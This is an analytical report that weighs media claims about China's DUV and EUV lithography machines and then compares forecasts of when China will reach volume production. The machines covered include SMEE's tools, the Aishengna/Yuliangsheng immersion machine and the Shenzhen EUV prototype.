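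Past claims give a rough idea of which kinds of report to believe. Late in 2023 a shareholder of SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, announced that SMEE had developed a 28 nm machine, then retracted the claim. In March 2025 Chinese media reported that Huawei would start trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026. No primary source confirmed this. In September 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists that China was still developing EUV machines and relied on DUV for now, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

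The Financial Times report of September 2025 has held up better, because The Information and Reuters gave similar accounts ten months later. In this small sample, large newsrooms seem to deserve more weight than unsourced claims in Chinese media.

Reports could also understate China's progress, because its companies have reasons to hide it. The United States put SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker with close links to Huawei, on its export blacklist in December 2024. Earlier that year, China's industry ministry listed two new domestic DUV machines without naming their makers and said they were not yet on the market, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Claims "Deep Ultraviolet Lithography Equipment Represents a Significant Technological Leap"*. A prototype could therefore be further along than public reports suggest, but a large fleet would be harder to hide, because it would involve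 many suppliers and fabs, and its chips would end up in products that outsiders can buy and take apart.

### SMEE's dry machines

The chipmaking machines that SMEE (Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment) sells are dry, with air between the lens and the wafer. They use light of 365 nm (i-line), 248 nm (KrF) or 193 nm (ArF).

In 2011, SMEE built a prototype of the SSA600, its 193 nm machine for making 90 nm chips, which leading chipmakers were already making in 2004. The machine never achieved sustained sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026). SMEE claimed in May 2025 that it had entered mass production. If SMEE's claim is right, the company took 14 years to get from prototype to volume production with a dry machine, about as long as ASML took with EUV.

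The best-documented machine is SMEE's SSC800/10, a KrF model. In December 2025 China's science ministry awarded SMEE a contract worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for it, according to TrendForce's *China's SMEE Reportedly Wins RMB 110M Lithography Tool Contract Amid Domestic Push* (2025). It has a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm, more than ten times the 1.3 nm overlay of a current ASML immersion machine, according to Chinese trade media, which checked the details after some commentators said that it could support a 28 nm process.

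The ministry awarded the contract without competition, under a confidential project code, and at a price far above the millions or low tens of millions of yuan that are usual for such tenders. The purchase is therefore good evidence that SMEE can supply a KrF machine and that the state wanted one. It doesn't show the limit of Chinese engineering, since the government may keep its most advanced projects out of public tenders.

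The KrF machine on the industry ministry's 2024 list also had a resolution of 110 nm, but its overlay was worse, at 25 nm. If it came from the same family, overlay improved from 25 to 15 nm in about 15 months. The other machine on the list used 193 nm light and had a listed overlay of 8 nm, which some readers mistakenly took to mean that it could make 8 nm chips.

In November 2026 SMEE exhibited cutaway models of the SSC800 and an i-line version, the SSB800, at a trade fair in Shanghai. According to 21世纪经济报道's *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026), the company said that more than 90% of key components were domestic, and that its machines had processed over ten million wafers on Chinese production lines and were running more than 92% of the time. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) also reported the claim about components.

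The wafer count is plausible. At 150 wafers per hour and 92% availability, one machine would take a little over eight years to process ten million wafers, so ten machines at half that pace would take less than two years. SMEE also said that its imaging matched that of foreign rivals, but that it was still catching up on overlay and throughput. The admission is more informative than the claim about imaging because the company had an incentive to exaggerate its progress.

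SMEE's claims about parts have been inconsistent. In March 2026 City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* described the technology on SMEE's stand as 100% in-house and quoted staff who reported "double-digit" annual sales growth. Eight months later SMEE itself put the figure at 90%. It gave no sales numbers at either event, and double-digit growth from a very small base could mean a few extra machines.

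Domestic suppliers provided 35% of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025 but only 18% of the lithography equipment, most of it for older nodes or for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware. Packaging machines, which print the coarse wiring that connects finished chips, also make up much of some large delivery totals. For example, the Chinese company AIMES had delivered more than 500 lithography systems by August 2025, but it shipped its first in-house 350 nm machine only that November, according to TrendForce.

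A KrF machine in volume production would help China with the less demanding layers of an advanced chip, but not with the finest ones. It would also not give China the starting point ASML had when it added water to a good dry machine. ASML's first immersion model had an overlay under 10 nm, while SMEE's KrF machine was at 15 nm in 2025.

### The immersion machine

The immersion machine that SMIC is testing comes from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company founded in 2022 with capital of 1 billion yuan ($149 million). The Financial Times describes Yuliangsheng as a spin-off from SiCarrier. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier, although the newspaper has reported close technical and business ties between the two. SiCarrier showed about 30 kinds of chipmaking equipment at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, but no lithography machine.

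SMIC began testing a DUV lithography machine code-named Mount Everest in September 2025. It is a 28 nm-class machine, meaning it can print each layer of a 28 nm chip in a single exposure. Such a machine can print lines as narrow as about 38 nm. SMIC aimed to make 7 nm chips on it by multipatterning, and sources told the Financial Times that 5 nm might be possible at lower yields. According to TrendForce, the sources also said that new DUV machines usually need at least a year of adjustment before they are stable enough for production. SMIC planned to bring the machine into its production lines from 2027.

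The Financial Times compared the machine at SMIC with ASML's NXT:1950i, introduced in 2008, while UBS put Chinese lithography roughly where ASML stood in 2004. ASML's 2004 immersion model had a numerical aperture of 0.85 and could not print 28 nm chips in single exposures. If the SMIC machine is of the 28 nm class, its resolution is well past the 2004 level, so the UBS comparison makes more sense as a judgement of how mature the surrounding industry is.

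In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* cited two people who said that a state-backed Shanghai company had begun making immersion machines. The figures of five machines for 2026 and about 20 for 2027 come from this report. A single source then told Reuters that the company was Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group and that it had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE.

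Company records support part of this account. They show that two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), and that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng, as The Straits Times reported. Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its operations. The state is probably funding a lithography project there, but the records don't show that its machines work.

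In September the Financial Times reported a higher number, with Yuliangsheng set to produce 12 DUV machines by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* notes that the newspaper describes Yuliangsheng as a separate company building its own machine, whereas Reuters had reported that Aishengna was taking over Yuliangsheng's staff.

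The shared address suggests that the two companies belong to one project, so adding five and 12 would probably count some machines twice. The higher figure could include prototypes, or the plan may have grown between July and September. A reasonable range for 2026 is five to 12 machines, and both figures are targets.

Huawei seems to be coordinating the effort. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the Financial Times that it plays "a project management role". Before Huawei took on that role, Chinese toolmakers had struggled to persuade fabs to spend time on unproven machines. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three other Chinese chip companies jointly called the country's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak". Industry leaders rarely speak this critically, and their description fits with the state's decision to merge teams under Aishengna.

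Domestic machines will find buyers even if they perform poorly. Since the end of 2025, Chinese fabs that add capacity have had to buy at least half of the new equipment from Chinese suppliers. The memory maker CXMT, one of the first planned customers, has no EUV machines and makes its most advanced memory with immersion DUV and multipatterning. It was on course to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 40,000 in 2020. However, CXMT and the Chinese memory maker YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, so neither will need to rely on domestic machines soon.

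### Deliveries and results so far

Reports disagree about whether Aishengna's first five machines have reached customers. On 30 July 2026, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* reported that the company had already delivered them. The same week, The Information and Reuters reported that five machines were the plan for the whole year and that deliveries to SMIC, CXMT and the chipmaker Hua Hong were still to come.

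The evidence favours the later delivery date. The Information's sources said delays at local suppliers held back output, which makes it unlikely that Aishengna had shipped its whole annual target by July. DIGITIMES may have reported planned deliveries as completed ones, or counted earlier prototypes. Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three machines for testing by late 2025, although nobody has confirmed the number.

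By September 2026, according to the Financial Times, SMIC and other chipmakers had bought and were testing Yuliangsheng machines, and Huawei was trying the machine on its own lines. This is fair evidence that a few Chinese immersion machines are in fabs, but the arrival of all five planned production units is still unconfirmed.

Engineers were still refining the machine and testing it on chips less complex than the AI processors the project ultimately aims to produce. SMIC continued to use ASML machines for production. A year of testing without volume output is normal for a new lithography machine, and this one was not due to enter production lines before 2027. The slow start is therefore not evidence for or against the programme.

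SMIC also has a demanding standard to meet. SemiAnalysis, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimates that SMIC's 7 nm process on ASML machines has about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. The immature machine in the earlier yield example, which added 0.01 at each exposure, would raise that figure to 0.48. A trial on simpler chips, which need fewer high-precision exposures, would hide much of this problem.

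When the news broke, JP Morgan Chase analysts wrote that having a handful of machines is different from having machines suitable for high-volume manufacturing. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* reports that the new machines could take many months to qualify and that they trail ASML's in performance and build quality.

### Foreign parts in the immersion machine

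Most components of Aishengna's machines are domestic, but some critical ones come from Japan, according to The Information's sources. A DUV machine has tens of thousands of parts in about a dozen main groups, and China is furthest behind in two of them, projection lenses and light sources.

Two people told the Financial Times that Yuliangsheng uses lenses made by ZEISS. ZEISS says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and industry insiders said the lenses could come from China's second-hand market. If the machines on trial do use ZEISS lenses, their resolution is weak evidence of what Chinese lens makers can do.

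Second-hand lenses would also limit how far production can grow. Building a new machine around a lens from a working ASML machine would add no capacity, so China would gain only from lenses taken from broken or idle machines. The plan for about 20 machines in 2027 therefore depends on finding about 20 lenses that other fabs don't need, or on a Chinese replacement.

Huawei's investment arm Habo and a second Huawei-backed fund have invested in one possible replacement, Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which spun out of the crystal maker Castech in 2022. One of the funds bought 37% of Zhiqi in 2023 for about $15 million, which values the company at roughly $40 million. By comparison, ASML paid about €1 billion for about a quarter of ZEISS's semiconductor business. Zhiqi has not publicly delivered a lens for an immersion machine.

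Lin, the Bernstein analyst, said that building a light source is easy but keeping it stable at high power is difficult. ASML's subsidiary Cymer, Japan's Gigaphoton and the laser maker Coherent hold more than 80% of the market for 193 nm lasers. The Chinese contender, Beijing RSLaser, shipped the country's first high-power laser of this general type in 2018. Its 193 nm prototype is meant for 90 nm and 65 nm class machines and fires 4,000 pulses per second, compared with about 6,000 for the lasers in immersion machines.

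A post on a Chinese investor site claims that SMEE's own 28 nm immersion machine uses a high-energy RSLaser source and is in the last stage of customer validation. SMEE announced a machine of this type, the SSA/800, in 2023, but no fab is known to use it in production. The post is weak evidence, especially since an earlier claim about the machine was retracted in 2023. SMEE's immersion work may have merged into Aishengna's.

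A lithography machine needs a coater/developer, known as a track, to apply the resist and develop it after exposure. Fabs buy the two as a matched set. Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market for tracks in 2022. China's Kingsemi makes tracks for 28 nm and is working on 14 nm.

Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for immersion resist. The chemical company Nata passed a customer's qualification for a 193 nm resist in December 2020 and expanded its plant to 50 tonnes a year, but its volume was still small in 2024. The chairman of its competitor Xuzhou B&C estimated that mass production of China's core advanced resists was five years away.

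These gaps need not delay the trials, because SMIC can use the imported resist and tracks that it already runs with its ASML machines. The gaps would matter if Japan stopped supplying resist and tracks, or if China wanted the whole production line to be domestic. In that case a fab would introduce a new machine, laser, track and resist at the same time, the combination that slowed EUV.

### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

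In December 2025 Reuters reported that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. The machine produced EUV light but had made no working chips. Its builders used parts from older ASML machines. More than 3,000 researchers were working on the programme. Huawei coordinated it, and SMEE was responsible for assembling the parts into a complete system.

The government aimed to produce working chips with the prototype by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. By the summer of 2026, the machine had not yet exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware.

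The account is detailed, but it comes from one newsroom and its unnamed sources, so the evidence is only fair. Yu's remark that China is developing EUV machines supports the general picture, as do Huawei's plans for its own chips. Yu described LogicFolding, a design method that shortens connections by moving beyond a flat layout, as a way to improve chips while access to some technologies is restricted. Huawei expects such methods to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. A company that expected good domestic EUV machines soon would have less need to invest in this workaround, though it might anyway.

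The Shenzhen prototype is at an earlier stage than ASML had reached in August 2006, when ASML shipped its own prototypes. One of those produced full-field test chips about a year and a half later. At that pace, the Shenzhen machine would have to print its first patterns by about mid-2027 to produce a test chip by the end of 2028. Its builders could move faster because they know which approach works, but parts salvaged from several machines may take longer to integrate.

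Separate reports describe a reverse-engineered prototype built around a Cymer light source that was intercepted on its way to another buyer. This prototype has produced no chips either. Because it depends on a single foreign light source, it cannot be copied in quantity until somebody learns to make that light source.

In June 2026 ASML denied a rumour that one of its EUV machines was in China. Smuggling a complete machine would be difficult, since each weighs around 180 tonnes and needs specialist installation. A smuggled machine would also be of limited use in production without ASML's support, because the main parts of the light source last only about a month of full use. It would be most useful as a model to study and as a way for chipmakers to start learning about EUV masks and resist.

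### EUV light sources

Several Chinese groups are developing EUV light sources, and they publish more than the Shenzhen laboratory does. ASML's current production sources deliver about 600 W, according to Tom's Hardware.

| Group | Method | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Lin Nan's team, Shanghai | A solid-state laser hits tin | 3.42% of the laser's energy becomes EUV light |
| Zhao Yongpeng's team, Harbin Institute of Technology | A laser vaporises tin and an electric discharge heats it | About 100 W |
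| Langdao Silex, Shanghai | Not established | 15 W, with a claimed 90% of parts domestic |
| Tsinghua University, Beijing | Bunches of electrons circulate in a ring and emit light in step | Still an academic project |

Lin Nan worked at ASML until 2021. His team uses a solid-state laser, which is more compact and wastes less electricity than the carbon dioxide laser ASML uses. Commercial use requires a conversion efficiency of about 5.5%, according to Tom's Hardware, and ASML's sources had reached 6% by 2018. With the 21.5 kilowatts of laser power that ASML used that year and the same losses on the way, the team's 3.42% would give about 140 W instead of 250 W. The team would also need a laser that powerful and a way to hit tens of thousands of droplets every second, and measuring efficiency tests neither.

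If the Harbin figure of 100 W refers to light that reaches the rest of the machine, it is about what the sources in ASML's customers' machines reached in the mid-2010s. That would allow about 57 wafers per hour in a machine otherwise as good as ASML's. If it refers to all the EUV light the plasma emits, and Harbin's source delivers the same share of that light as ASML's 2018 source did, about a fifth, it would deliver about 19 W, enough for 11 wafers per hour. Companies in Europe and Japan also tried discharge sources for EUV lithography, but ASML chose laser-driven ones for its production machines.

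Li reported in October 2026 that Langdao Silex's light source was three to five years from mass production, and that its main problems were power and long-term stability. Even if the company keeps to that schedule, it will have only a light source, not a complete lithography machine. The figure for domestic parts comes from the company itself.

The Tsinghua design would need a ring 100 to 150 metres around. Like the accelerator that xLight plans in the United States, it would avoid the tin droplets and the contamination they cause, but nobody has yet built one for chipmaking.

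### EUV mirrors and resist

There is less public evidence on China's EUV mirrors than on its light sources, although the mirrors may be the harder problem. The light reflects off about ten mirrors and loses some intensity at each, so if every mirror reflected 63% of the light instead of 68%, only about half as much would reach the wafer. The machine would then need about twice the source power for the same throughput.

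The best-known Chinese work is from the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, which printed 32 nm lines in resist with a small two-mirror EUV system in a project that passed state review in 2017. Immersion DUV can print lines almost as fine in one exposure, while ASML's EUV machines, which use six mirrors to project the pattern, can print 13 nm lines. This shows that Chinese engineers could make and align EUV mirrors at laboratory scale almost a decade ago. For production machines, they would still have to make much larger mirrors, keep their shape accurate to a fraction of a nanometre and repeat this for every machine.

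Chinese work on EUV resist is also mostly at the laboratory stage. In 2025, chemists at Tsinghua University published a tellurium-based resist that printed 18 nm lines. Nata still had little volume in 193 nm resist four years after its first product passed a customer's tests, which suggests that moving an EUV resist from the laboratory to a factory would take a long time. Testing an EUV resist also requires an EUV machine, and China has none that prints at production quality.

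### Where each machine stands

The table places each machine on the ladder of milestones from first light to a fleet.

| Machine | Highest milestone with reasonable support | Evidence | What would move it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMEE's KrF machine, SSC800 | Volume production | Fair: company claims, plus a state tender | Named fabs running dozens of them |
| SMEE's dry 193 nm machine, SSA600 | First chips sold | Weak: company claims | Repeat orders from a named chipmaker |
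| SMEE's immersion machine, SSA/800 | None | Weak: a retracted claim and an online post | A customer that confirms it has the machine |
| Yuliangsheng and Aishengna's immersion machine | Pre-production machine | Fair: three newsrooms broadly agree | Chips on sale with layers that it printed |
| Shenzhen EUV prototype | First light | Fair: one detailed investigation | A legible pattern on a wafer |
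| Changchun's two-mirror EUV system | First printed pattern | Strong for the laboratory result | A working chip, which would need a full-size machine |

The light sources at Harbin, Shanghai and Langdao Silex have all produced light, but none is known to be part of a machine that prints. A useful next result would be power sustained for hours at a steady dose.

The most informative evidence about the immersion machine would be its throughput, overlay and yield on production wafers at a named fab. Deliveries close to the planned 20 in 2027 would show that the suppliers can keep up. Replacing the ZEISS lens with a Chinese one would show that output could keep growing without second-hand parts. Repeat orders from a chipmaker with spare ASML machines would be especially convincing, because that customer could use those machines instead.

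ASML's sales to China are, for now, a poor indicator of whether Chinese chipmakers are switching to domestic machines. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 14% in the second, but export rules, earlier stockpiling and growth elsewhere could by themselves explain the fall.

Taking chips apart would also reveal less about DUV than about EUV. A chip printed on a domestic immersion machine may look much like one printed on an ASML machine, but patterns printed in a single EUV exposure can be recognisable in the finished chip. A Chinese processor with such patterns would be hard to explain without an EUV machine. To show that the machine was Chinese, investigators would then have to rule out both a foreign fab and an ASML machine in China.

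## Forecasts of when China reaches volume production

Forecasts of when China will have its own EUV machines run from 2027 to 2044, and for immersion DUV from 2027 to 2038. Much of this spread comes from forecasters predicting different milestones. One means a single working machine, while another means fabs selling 5 nm chips made on many such machines. ASML took 14 years to get from the first milestone to the second.

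The most precisely defined forecast is by Low, Turner and Dean, published in June 2026 for the AI Futures Project and The Substrate. They show their calculations, so readers can change an assumption and see how the forecast changes.

### The base-rate forecast

Low, Turner and Dean forecast when Chinese immersion machines able to make 7 nm chips, and Chinese EUV machines able to make chips of 5 nm and below, will enter large-scale commercial use. Their base rate, a forecast based on how long similar things took before, comes from ASML alone because ASML dominates the markets for both types of machine.

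Their industry method adds the time the world's industry took to get from first serious work to volume production to the year China began. For EUV, they count 23 years, from the founding of Intel's consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. China's start is harder to date. It could be 2015, when the industrial plan "Made in China 2025" made EUV a national goal, or 2021, when SiCarrier was founded and Huawei, which had lost access to TSMC the year before, began working with the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

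In their product method, they instead identify the ASML machine that China's best one resembles and add the time ASML needed from there. In their judgement, the Shenzhen EUV prototype of 2025 resembles ASML's prototypes of 2006 or 2008. They match Yuliangsheng's immersion machine, which SMIC began testing in 2025, to ASML's machines of 2007. From 2007, ASML took eight years to produce a model capable of 7 nm, and TSMC took 11 years to make 7 nm chips commercially.

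| Milestone and method | Time the pioneer needed | Added to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, industry | 23 years (1997–2020) | 2015, the industrial plan | 2038 |
| EUV, industry | 23 years (1997–2020) | 2021, Huawei's entry | 2044 |
| EUV, product | 12 years (2008–2020) | 2025, the prototype | 2037 |
| EUV, product | 14 years (2006–2020) | 2025, the prototype | 2039 |
| Immersion DUV, industry | 30 years (1988–2018) | 2002, SMEE's founding | 2032 |
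| Immersion DUV, industry | 27 years (1991–2018) | 2011, SMEE's first KrF machine | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, product | 8 years (2007–2015) | 2025, the trial at SMIC | 2033 |
| Immersion DUV, product | 11 years (2007–2018) | 2025, the trial at SMIC | 2036 |

The 30 years in the fifth row start with Nikon's first DUV research machine, and the 27 years in the sixth start with ASML's first commercial KrF machine. The forecasters treat the midpoint of each range as the median. The median is then about 2035 for immersion DUV by either method, and 2041 or 2038 for EUV. They conclude that any forecast placing either milestone in the 2020s needs strong justification.

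The product method in effect assumes that China stays a fixed number of years behind ASML. If the Shenzhen prototype in 2025 was where ASML stood in 2006, China is 19 years behind and will reach ASML's 2020 position in 2039. Each year of error in that match moves the forecast by one year. The ranges in the table cover uncertainty about where China stands today and when it started, but not the possibility that China moves faster or slower than ASML did.

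Low, Turner and Dean discuss many reasons why China might be faster or slower, but they do not quantify them. That omission matters more than any of the dates. At one and a half times ASML's pace, the 12 to 14 years in the product method would shrink to eight or nine, and Chinese EUV would arrive in 2033 or 2034. At two thirds of ASML's pace, it would take 18 to 21 years and arrive between 2043 and 2046.

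### What happens when the dates change

The next table changes one assumption at a time, keeping ASML's pace.

| Changed assumption | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV: China's effort starts in 2008, when the state renewed a failed programme | 2008 + 27 or 30 | 2035–2038 |
| Immersion DUV: each Chinese start takes the other interval | 2002 + 27; 2011 + 30 | 2029–2041 |
| Immersion DUV: count from ASML's first 193 nm machine (1998) and SMEE's prototype (2011) | 2011 + 20 | 2031 |
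| Immersion DUV: count from ASML's first immersion shipment (2004) and the trial at SMIC | 2025 + 14 | 2039 |
| Immersion DUV: the machine at SMIC matches ASML's NXT:1950i of 2008 | 2025 + 7 or 10 | 2032–2035 |
| EUV: China's effort starts in 2008 | 2008 + 23 | 2031 |
| EUV: the Shenzhen prototype matches ASML's pre-production machine of 2010 | 2025 + 10 | 2035 |
| EUV: the prototype makes its first test chips in 2028, as ASML's did in 2008 | 2028 + 12 | 2040 |
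| EUV: the same, but in 2030 | 2030 + 12 | 2042 |

The earliest forecasts depend on the weakest assumptions. The 2029 forecast for immersion DUV assumes that SMEE at its founding in 2002 matched ASML in 1991, when ASML was already selling a KrF machine. Low, Turner and Dean concede that even their own 2002 start favors SMEE, because ASML inherited years of research from Philips and SMEE started closer to scratch. The 2031 forecast for immersion DUV compares a machine that ASML sold with one that SMEE only prototyped. If SMEE's claim to have entered mass production in 2025 marks its first real sales, the same 20-year interval gives 2045.

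A 2008 start for China's EUV work has some support. The Changchun institute's small two-mirror system passed its state review in 2017, so some Chinese work must predate the 2015 plan. But laboratory optics work is far from comparable to the 1997 consortium, a $250 million programme led by a chipmaker. The match to 2010 is harder to defend, since ASML's machine that year was complete and on its way to Samsung.

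Matching China's progress to ASML's in 2008, which gives the published date of 2037, also looks generous. ASML's prototype in Albany printed full-field test chips early that year, but the Shenzhen machine had not exposed a wafer by the summer of 2026. If it makes its first working chips in 2028, the official target, it would reach volume production in 2040 at ASML's pace. If it makes them in 2030, which Reuters' sources thought more realistic, it would do so in 2042. Even if China meets its own target, it could reach volume production later than the product method predicts.

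The two methods share one company's history and the same end dates of 2018 and 2020, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts would be.

### The July 2026 report of machines in production

A month after the forecast came out, The Information reported that China had begun making immersion machines. Some of the press treated this as a refutation of the forecast. The headline of ChinaTechNews' *Mid-2030s at the earliest* (2026) said that analysts had written off China's ambitions but that the first machines would ship that year.

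The headline was wrong to say "at the earliest", because Low, Turner and Dean's range was centred on the mid-2030s and began in 2032. It also misstated what they had forecast, which was large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips, whereas the July report was about the manufacture of 28 nm-class machines, five of them in 2026. The forecast already accounted for Yuliangsheng's plan to mass-produce such machines by 2027.

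Tom's Hardware reported that the first units were due at fabs for validation on production lines, not for volume output. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said that building immersion machines that run around the clock for a whole year is very difficult (Liu, 2026, *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*).

China's production plan provides a rough check on the product method. At the end of 2005, ASML expected to ship 20 to 25 immersion machines in 2006, and China plans to make about 20 in 2027. Measured by output, China would therefore be 21 years behind ASML, compared with the 18 years the forecast assumes. Adding 21 years to ASML's dates for 7 nm gives 2036 to 2039. Output is a poor measure of a machine's quality, and the Chinese machine prints finer patterns than ASML's did in 2006. But nothing in the July report supports an earlier date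 for 7 nm.

The forecast would be wrong if commercial 7 nm chips with critical layers printed on Chinese machines appeared in quantity well before 2032. SMIC planned to bring the Yuliangsheng machine into production lines from 2027, so a serious test could come within a few years.

### Other forecasts for immersion DUV

UBS's forecast seems to conflict most with this one. Its analysts, led by Francois-Xavier Bouvignies, think Chinese immersion machines are two to five years from high-volume manufacturing (2028 to 2031), according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. The analysts studied Chinese patents on light sources and laser subsystems. Bouvignies wrote of China's EUV technology, "They seem to be at a similar stage to ASML in 2004," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*.

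"High-volume manufacturing" can mean that a toolmaker builds many machines or that chipmakers use them to make many chips. Tom's Hardware describes the forecast as covering both, but no account of it specifies a node, so a 28 nm process would qualify. If the forecast refers to 28 nm, ASML's record from 2004 fits UBS's range well, because ASML's first immersion model for volume production was due to ship in 2006 and chipmakers adopted the technology widely in 2007. For 7 nm, ASML took 11 years from 2004 to build a capable model, and TSMC took 14 to produce 7 nm chips. Adding those intervals to 2026 gives a much later date, 2037 to 2040.

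Extending UBS's comparison to the AI Futures Project's milestone gives a slightly later date than the AI Futures Project's own forecast. The two forecasts differ by a few years on how advanced China's machines are now, and UBS considers them less advanced.

Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully indigenised DUV tools by 2030, according to the AI Futures Project. Making the tools entirely from Chinese parts would be a large step even if they printed nothing finer than 28 nm, because the machines on trial reportedly contain ZEISS lenses and Japanese components. This could happen before or after large-scale 7 nm production, so Patel's date implies little about when that production would start.

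Two crowd forecasts also cover immersion machines. One is a question on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, about whether a Chinese-made immersion machine would be in use for volume production "anywhere before 2028". A list of questions on the site showed a probability of 80% in September 2025. The milestone is comparatively easy because it can be met anywhere and at any node. One fab using Chinese machines for undemanding layers might satisfy it. SMIC's plan for 2027 makes that possible, but the AI Futures Project's milestone would still be years away.

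The think tank RAND ran a similar crowd platform, which has since closed. In late 2024, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) asked forecasters how likely this was before 1 January 2026. The machines had to be able to process at least 140 wafers per hour, about half the speed of a leading ASML model, and research and demonstration machines did not count. The crowd put the chance at 37%. Reports from 2025 show only a few prototypes under test and no published throughput, so on public evidence the answer was no.

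RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compares this crowd with a Delphi panel, in which experts answer in a structured workshop. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, the panel was slightly more accurate and put more weight on how little time China had. Only the 2026 deadline has passed, so the accuracy comparison can rest on one question at most.

In an article on how to build "China's ASML", a group of Chinese academics and executives called for a secure 28 nm production chain, stable 14 nm production, and a fully domestic 7 nm line in trial operation. Low, Turner and Dean read this as a goal for the five-year plan that ends in 2030. A trial line in 2030 would point to large-scale 7 nm production in the early 2030s, at the early end of their range. The goal is therefore compatible with the base rate.

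### Forecasts for EUV

UBS expects no viable Chinese alternative to ASML's EUV machines within a decade, or by 2036. Headlines shortened this to "this decade", which ends in 2030. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, called a one-off demonstration possible but a system for high-volume manufacturing "within the next decade" unlikely. The Star's headline, *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade*, also gave the shorter period.

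UBS's comparison with ASML in 2004 also implies volume production around 2041, later than the decade UBS mentions. TrendForce reports that UBS placed ASML's 2004 position roughly 15 years before the mass production of EUV systems, and 2041 is 15 years after 2026.

The best-known figure comes from Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, who told the Dutch newspaper NRC in December 2024 that because of the ban on EUV exports, "China will lag 10 to 15 years behind the West", as Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* translates it. TrendForce reports the same meaning. Fouquet was describing a gap in chipmaking that follows from the ban, but the figure is often misread as a prediction of when China would build an EUV machine.

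He repeated the figure in November 2026 on Semafor's podcast *Future Proof*. The Chinese site 快科技 correctly reported it as a lag of about 10 to 15 years caused by the lack of EUV, but its headline gave the figure as the time China needs to catch up and have an EUV machine. If he had meant that, his forecast would have slipped from 2034–2039 to 2036–2041 in the two years between the interviews, whereas the lag he described has stayed the same.

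Converting a lag into a date requires further assumptions. TSMC began 5 nm production in 2020, so a country 10 to 15 years behind would follow between 2030 and 2035. That is earlier than the AI Futures Project's range, but China might reach 5 nm with immersion machines, at a poor yield, without EUV. SMIC's 7 nm chips appeared in phones only five years after TSMC's, and SMIC made them on machines bought from ASML.

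Frank Rohmund, who heads ZEISS's semiconductor business, told Bloomberg TV in September 2026 that 15 years was "a reasonable estimate" for China to develop an EUV machine, according to 권 (2026), in *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과*. That would be about 2041. He was commenting on a figure already in circulation, and he did not define "develop". He also said that the pace of Chinese progress is hard to judge. His opinion is valuable mainly because ZEISS makes the optics, which Ahn counts among the biggest remaining obstacles.

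Forecasts of dates before 2030 mostly describe milestones that come before volume production. Patel predicted "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030, which could mean any machine not yet in volume production. Reuters reported that the Chinese government's target for 2028 is working chips from the Shenzhen prototype. A Korea Herald article carried by The Star instead describes the goal as starting mass production by 2028, and Ahn's scepticism was about that version. The target Reuters reported is ambitious but does not require a production-ready machine.

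The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, asked seven experts in 2021 when China would develop an internationally competitive photolithography industry. The AI Futures Project objects that this question is vague, and Canon's example supports the objection. Canon sells lithography machines worldwide but makes no EUV machines and few if any immersion ones. A Chinese company could do the same and count as competitive. The experts' ranking of obstacles is more useful. They rated skilled staff about as important as investment, access to blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined.

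Metaculus volunteers were far more optimistic about EUV than the companies. Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023) requires a "fully functional EUV lithography machine", which one prototype might satisfy. In three snapshots from 2025, with 27 or 28 forecasters, the median date ranged from June 2027 to April 2028. One snapshot gave a one-in-four chance that the machine would exist by mid-September 2025. When that date passed, the only reported prototype produced light but no chips, which suggests that at least the early part of the distribution was too optimistic.

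A second Metaculus question was whether a Chinese fab would have "a volume production process that uses EUV photolithography" before 2033, and the probability in September 2025 was 90%. The title does not require the machine to be Chinese. Imported machines would fit its wording if the export ban ended, and a smuggled machine would fit if a fab could run it in volume, which is unlikely.

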